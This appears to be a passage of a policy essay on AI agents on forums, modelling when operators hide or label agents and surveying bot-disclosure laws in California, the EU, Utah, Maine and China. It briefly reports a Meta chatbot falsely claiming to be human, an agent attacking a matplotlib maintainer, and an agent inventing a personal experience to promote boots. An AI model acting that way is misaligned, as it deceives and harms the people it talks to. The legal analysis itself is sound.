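Even the 36% is optimistic for the spammer, who would probably earn almost nothing from a labelled agent. If a label is worth nothing, the threshold is 91% whether or not the site allows labelled agents. A labelled channel mainly changes the behaviour of operators with a legitimate use for it, so a site still needs detection, limits on new accounts and human checks for the rest.

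The model also assumes that operators calculate, but some will obey a ban because it is the rule, and others may start without finding out what the rules are. Operators also act on their own estimate of the risk of being caught, which they may base on how many obvious bots they see on the site. The risk grows the longer an agent stays. If a site has a 5% chance of finding a disguised agent each month, the chance over a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. That might worry someone building a reputation slowly, but a spammer who needs an account for three days can ignore it.

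A ban can still be the right choice for some sites. A labelled channel will attract some operators who would otherwise have stayed away, and a site whose members come for human company may prefer a few hidden agents to many labelled ones. Such a site can keep the ban and reduce what a disguised agent gains. If new accounts couldn't vote or start threads for their first few months, hiding might be worth 7 instead of 10, and the threshold under a ban would fall from 33% to 26%, though human newcomers would have to wait for the same rights.

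## What bot-disclosure laws require

An operator may be legally required to label an agent. California has required some bots to disclose that they are bots since 2019, and the European Union, China and several other American states have since passed similar rules. The laws differ in whom they bind. California's applies to a person who uses a bot to deceive someone, while the EU's applies mainly to the company that makes the agent.

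### California's narrow rule

California's bot law, usually called SB 1001, took effect on 1 July 2019. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot to communicate with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the bot's user also intends to deceive the person about the content of the message and is trying to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

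Suppose an agent that passes for a hiker recommends a pair of boots and gives their weight and price correctly. Its operator has misled readers about who is speaking, but perhaps not about the boots. If the agent also says it wore them across the Pyrenees, the content is false too, and a prosecutor has a much better case.

The prosecutor would still have to prove what the operator intended. This was probably easier with the scripted accounts of 2018, whose owners had to write the lie themselves. Someone who tells an autonomous agent to mention a shop's boots where relevant may never learn that it invented a walking holiday to do so.

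Most accounts shared by a person and an agent also fall outside the law. The California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 17940* (2018) defines a bot as an account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. If a person writes 40 of an account's posts each month and an agent writes the other 60, the account is probably not a bot under this definition. The same section defines a large online platform as one with at least 10 million monthly American visitors, but the ban doesn't use that term, so it applies on small public forums too.

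SB 1001 sets no penalty of its own. According to the compliance guide *Disclosure Requirements*, the state enforces it through California's general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. SB 1001 imposes no duty on online platform providers.

In 2025, lawmakers tried to replace this with a much broader rule. *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, explains that the bill would have dropped the tests of intent and purpose. Anyone using a bot that people could mistake for a human would have had to make sure the bot identified itself in its first message and answered truthfully if asked. The bill would also have set a penalty of $1,000 per violation and repealed the clause that exempts platforms.

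The committee's analysis quotes tests by the magazine WIRED that show why a separate rule might be needed to make chatbots answer truthfully when asked whether they are AI. When WIRED put that question to a Meta chatbot modelled on a famous chef, the chatbot replied, "I'm the real deal, baby!", although Meta had put a notice under the chatbot's name saying that an AI generated the messages.

The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2. Microsoft supported the bill, and a committee reviewing it knew of no opposition. It then went to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which examines costs. Staff there warned that the new penalty might bring more lawsuits and "potentially significant costs" for the courts (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *AB 410 (Wilson)*, 2025). The committee held the bill back on 29 August 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025). A 2026 copy of California's code lists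 no change to the definition of a bot since 2018.

### What the EU requires of agents

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of an AI system to design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name. The requirement applies regardless of motive, and the only general exception is for cases where it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI.

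The EU postponed other parts of the Act in 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, but Article 50 stayed on schedule and took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add hidden, machine-readable marks to the systems' output. That deadline has passed, so the whole article now applies.

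The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, give coding agents and bots on social networks as examples of systems that must identify themselves. The duty covers everyone the agent interacts with, including strangers who never asked to deal with it. Since a provider often can't predict who an agent will meet, it must build the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person.

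Under the guidelines, an agent should also disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, would have met only half of this standard, because it said it was an agent but nobody knew whose it was. The Commission doesn't specify whether a pseudonym would be enough. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice, which makes the final decision, might reject the requirement to disclose this person because the article itself only requires telling people that they are interacting with an AI.

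A single prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but each new person needs one. Readers of a public thread arrive at different times, so in effect every post needs a label. The Commission rejects notices that appear only in terms of use, marks that only a machine can read, vague words such as "assistant", and general statements that a website uses AI. It also rejects anything people can easily overlook, so a label only on an account's profile might fail. An agent must always disclose that it is an AI when someone asks.

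The exception for obvious cases applies only when "almost no doubt" remains. It covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers, who have no reason to expect a person. It would hardly cover an agent that sends a pull request to a public project, where maintainers expect people and often ask the author questions.

The disclosure duty does not apply when a person properly reviews an AI-drafted reply and then sends it, because the reader is dealing with a person. A system whose sole purpose is scientific research is also exempt. The Commission gives the example of a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. A repeat of the University of Zurich's experiment on r/changemyview might therefore comply with Article 50, but it would still break the community's rules, and research ethics and data protection law would still apply.

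### Who the provider is when people build their own agents

Article 50 is fairly easy to apply to an agent that a company sells ready to use. Even then, the duty to inform people falls on the company, not its customer. A customer who tells the agent not to disclose that it is an AI doesn't seem to break this part of the article, unless they have changed the system so much that they become its provider.

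Article 50 is harder to apply to OpenClaw. Free and open-source systems have to comply with it, but the Commission exempts free components that are not themselves AI systems. OpenClaw has no model of its own, so its developers could argue that it is only a component. The provider might then be the person who connects it to a model and starts it. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt from the duties of users, but not from those of providers, so a hobbyist could owe the same duty as a large company. A court might find that reading strained, and few regulators would pursue such a person first.

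### Text on matters of public interest

Another part of Article 50 applies to deployers, the Act's term for users of an AI system, excluding hobbyists. Deployers must visibly label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The Commission counts opinions as well as facts, and its list of subjects includes politics, public health, and any scientific or cultural development that people might debate. It doesn't count text in a small closed group as published.

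Deployers can leave off the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The review must at least check the facts, so correcting the spelling or asking another AI to edit the text is not enough. The responsible person or office should also be publicly identified, with contact details. The exception doesn't cover text that an autonomous agent publishes without review.

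TomWikiAssist's Wikipedia articles about AI safety look like text of this kind, and people in Europe can read them. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, could reply that he ran the agent for personal reasons, which would mean he was not a deployer. On many forums, whether the rule applies will depend on why the operator runs the agent, because hobbyists and companies can run identical agents there.

National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone who thinks a provider or deployer has broken the rules may complain to them. The Commission's AI Office takes over when one company provides both the model and the agent built on it, or when the agent is part of a very large platform. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, it is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to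 €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €1 million could be fined up to €30,000.

### Utah, Maine and China

In ordinary sales, the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a supplier, roughly a business that deals with consumers, to disclose that a consumer is talking to an AI if the consumer asks. The request must be "clear and unambiguous", so "Are you a bot?" would count but "You sound odd today" probably wouldn't. People in licensed occupations must disclose without being asked when the AI handles sensitive matters such as health data or financial advice. A business whose AI identifies itself at the start and throughout is safe from enforcement.

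Utah can fine violators up to $2,500 per violation. The state amended parts of the chapter in 2026, but the disclosure duty may still expire. Lawmakers set the state's AI policy act to repeal automatically in July 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025).

The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) requires anyone who uses a chatbot in trade with consumers to notify them clearly that it isn't human if a reasonable consumer could mistake it for one. Unlike in California, the state doesn't have to prove intent. The law firm Verrill (2025) explains that Maine's Attorney General can seek up to $1,000 per violation and that consumers may be able to sue as well.

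China makes platforms responsible for much of the labelling. Its rules on AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, require AI services to add visible labels and hidden marks to their output, and users to declare AI content when they post it. Platforms must check for the hidden marks and add their own notice. If a post has no mark or declaration but shows signs of AI, the platform must label it as suspected AI content. This covers operators who would not label their content voluntarily, but it relies on a kind of detection that wrongly flags some human writing, which then carries a public label of suspicion.

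| Law | Who must act | What triggers the duty | What satisfies it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1001 | Anyone using a bot | Intent to deceive, in order to sell something or sway a vote | Clear and conspicuous disclosure | $2,500 per violation, through another law |
| EU, interaction with people | The agent's provider | Direct contact with a person, unless the AI is obvious | Clear notice by the first exchange | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
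| EU, public-interest text | A deployer | Publishing the text | A visible label, or human review with editorial responsibility | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Utah, consumer sales | A supplier | A clear question from the consumer | A truthful answer | $2,500 per violation |
| Maine | Anyone trading with a consumer | A reasonable consumer could take the AI for a human | Clear and conspicuous notice | $1,000 per violation |
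| China | AI services, users and platforms | AI content, generated or posted | Visible labels and hidden marks | Set by other internet laws |

Penalties of this kind could change whether an operator hides or labels an agent. In the earlier example, hiding was worth 10 − 30q, where q is the chance of being caught, and labelling became the better choice once q passed 13%. If every operator who was caught also paid a fine worth 30, hiding would be worth 10 − 60q, and the threshold would fall to about 7%. But if regulators fined only one in 100 of the operators a site caught, the fine would average 0.3 per caught operator, and the threshold would hardly move. A modest fine that regulators often impose may therefore deter hiding more than a huge one they almost never impose.

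Federal attempts to override American states' AI laws have had limited success. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on such laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court, but a presidential order can't repeal a state law. A national bot-disclosure bill introduced in the Senate in 2018 did not pass.

### Four agents under these laws

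Suppose an agent sends a small fix to a volunteer project and answers the maintainers' questions. California's law doesn't apply, because the agent isn't selling anything or discussing an election. Utah's and Maine's laws don't apply either, because a free contribution is not a consumer purchase.

In the EU, the provider must design the agent to identify itself to the maintainers. The rule on hidden marks exempts code and the comments in it, but not the agent's replies in the discussion. The EU thus treats the conversation more strictly than the code, much as many open-source projects do in their own rules.

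California's law doesn't cover an agent that argues for lower immigration with no election in view, even if it pretends to be human. If it makes the same argument to help a candidate win an election, it may be covered. The line between the two is unclear. In Stanford CIS's *A California law now means chatbots have to disclose they’re not human*, law professor Ryan Calo asked how anyone would know that a bot was influencing an election, and whether the uncertainty would discourage people from running lawful bots. Utah's and Maine's laws concern consumers and don't cover political argument.

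EU law covers the agent year-round. Its provider must make it identify itself as an AI, and a political party or lobby group that runs it must also label the text it publishes. A private citizen who runs the agent as a hobby does not have to label the text.

An agent praising a product is the case American lawmakers had most clearly in mind. California's law covers an agent that deceives readers in order to sell, whether a shop or an enthusiast runs it. Maine's law covers a seller's agent that consumers could mistake for a satisfied customer. Utah's law lets the seller wait to disclose the agent until somebody asks.

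For commercial posts, other laws matter more than the bot laws. A US federal rule in force since October 2024 bans businesses from creating or buying reviews attributed to people who don't exist, and EU consumer law bans traders from posing as consumers. The EU's rule on public-interest text doesn't normally cover advertising, unless it makes claims about matters such as health or safety. The Commission's guidelines could still help readers if they led agents to name the companies they work for.

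If a seller's agent has no label but always answers honestly when asked whether it is a bot, it does all that Utah requires for an ordinary sale. Honest answers also make intent to deceive harder to prove in California, but an answer on the fourth page of a thread may not be conspicuous enough to count as a defence.

In the EU, an agent that says it is a bot only when asked discloses too late, because people should know from the first exchange. This is probably too late in Maine as well if a consumer has already mistaken the agent for a person. Disclosure on request also works worse on a forum than in a private chat, since one member may ask while 200 others read only the agent's recommendation.

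| The agent | California | EU | Utah | Maine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers free code | Not covered | Must identify itself | Not covered | Not covered |
| Argues about politics | Covered only if it deceives people to sway an election | Must identify itself, and deployers must label the text | Not covered | Not covered |
| Praises a product | Covered if it deceives people to sell | Must identify itself | A seller's agent must answer if asked | A seller's agent must give notice if people could take it for a human |
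| Sells without a label but answers honestly | Hard to prove a violation | Too late | Enough | Probably too late |

Bot-disclosure laws in the United States have their widest gaps in the discussions this debate is mostly about, where people review code, argue or help each other without pay. EU law formally covers most of these discussions, but its main duty falls on providers, and it is weakest where people assemble their own agents.

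### The free-speech objection

AB 410 would have closed most of the gaps in California's law, but courts might strike down a law that broad. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it, and a mandatory label is compelled speech. In *Regulating Bot Speech*, Lamo and Calo (2019) argue that blanket disclosure laws conflict with the First Amendment, though they accept narrower laws for particular harms.

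Lamo and Calo argue, in part, that a blanket bot-disclosure law would fit its purpose poorly. Courts allow the government to require factual statements from businesses if these are reasonably related to preventing deception, and they have upheld disclosure rules for election advertising, but neither reason covers an artist's bot. @MagicRealismBot, for example, posted tiny surreal stories on Twitter, and Lamo and Calo argue that such accounts depend on readers not knowing whether a person is behind them. They add that a blanket law would also do too little, because many of the harms come from the number of bots, and a thousand labelled accounts can still push a topic up a list of trends.

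They worry more about enforcement. If an anonymous account keeps criticising a local politician, the politician could tell a prosecutor that it must be an unlabelled bot. A person running the account may then have to come forward to prove they are human, revealing their identity to the politician. The Supreme Court has protected anonymous political writing for decades. In 1995, it struck down an Ohio law that required names and addresses on campaign leaflets.

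Finally, mandatory labels let a platform, or a foreign government that dislikes what some bots post, remove all bots with one filter. Lamo and Calo fear that this would stifle a new kind of expression before anyone knew what it was good for.

These points count much more against AB 410 than against California's current law. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* warns that broad labelling rules could silence people and threaten anonymity, but calls California's law narrowly tailored and a possible template. Weaver (2018), in *Everything Is Not Terminator*, supported that law when it was still a bill but wanted it improved. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, suggests widening the part about commerce so that the law doesn't seem to target political speech. The law's narrowness protects it in court, but also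 means it doesn't cover the coder or the springtime campaigner.

Exceptions can address the worry about how disclosure laws affect art. The EU's rule on public-interest text does not cover AI-generated fantasy novels, and an account that only posts stories and never responds to anyone is probably not "interacting" with people.

The danger of unmasking anonymous speakers is more serious, and it has grown. Lamo and Calo wrote in 2019 that people could usually prove they were human just by holding a conversation, but that no longer works. A personhood credential would let the politician's critic show anonymously that a person holds the account. It would not show whether a person wrote the posts, which is what California's definition of a bot depends on, so a determined prosecutor could still demand more proof.

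The EU's approach avoids much of this problem because a regulator can test whether a company's agent identifies itself without investigating anyone who posts. An American state could also place the duty on companies that sell agents. But the law would not cover people who build their own, and the companies would have free-speech claims too.

The objection about sorting is weakest for a forum that people run for themselves. Members who want to talk only to humans are exercising their freedom to choose their company, and a label helps them do so without inspecting everyone else. The objection is much stronger when a government does the sorting. Lamo and Calo's fear that platforms would simply ban bots has partly come true, but Hacker News and Wikipedia restricted agents for their own reasons, without a law requiring it.

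### Admission remains the site's decision

These laws leave each site to decide whether to allow agents that comply with them. Under the same law, Hacker News can ban agents and Reddit can label them. California's SB 1001 imposes no duty on platforms, even when an undisclosed bot is selling something in their threads. The European Commission doesn't hold sites responsible under the AI Act for posts that other people's agents write, and only encourages sites to preserve the labels and help readers detect AI content. China goes further and requires platforms to label AI posts, but it doesn't require them to refuse those posts.

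The laws also cover only part of what a site has to decide. They deal with what an agent writes, in a reply or a new thread, and don't regulate how much it may read. They do little about its votes, so a site could comply with every law in the table and still let one operator's 30 agents choose its top post.

When an agent identifies itself as EU law requires, a site that bans agents, such as Hacker News, can easily remove it, so operators who obey the law have to stay away. Lawmakers who want agents to identify themselves therefore depend on at least some sites to accept agents that do.

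In an opinion piece for BuzzFeed News, Calo and Lamo suggested that governments might do better to hold platforms accountable for doing too little about the problems bots cause. That could bring better defences against false majorities and floods of bot posts, which labels don't stop. It would probably also lead cautious platforms to exclude more agents, including useful ones, because removing an account is easier than defending it to a regulator.

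The European Commission's order that Meta let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp comes closest to a legal right of admission. The order is based on competition law, so it would not help an agent that a volunteer-run forum had turned away.
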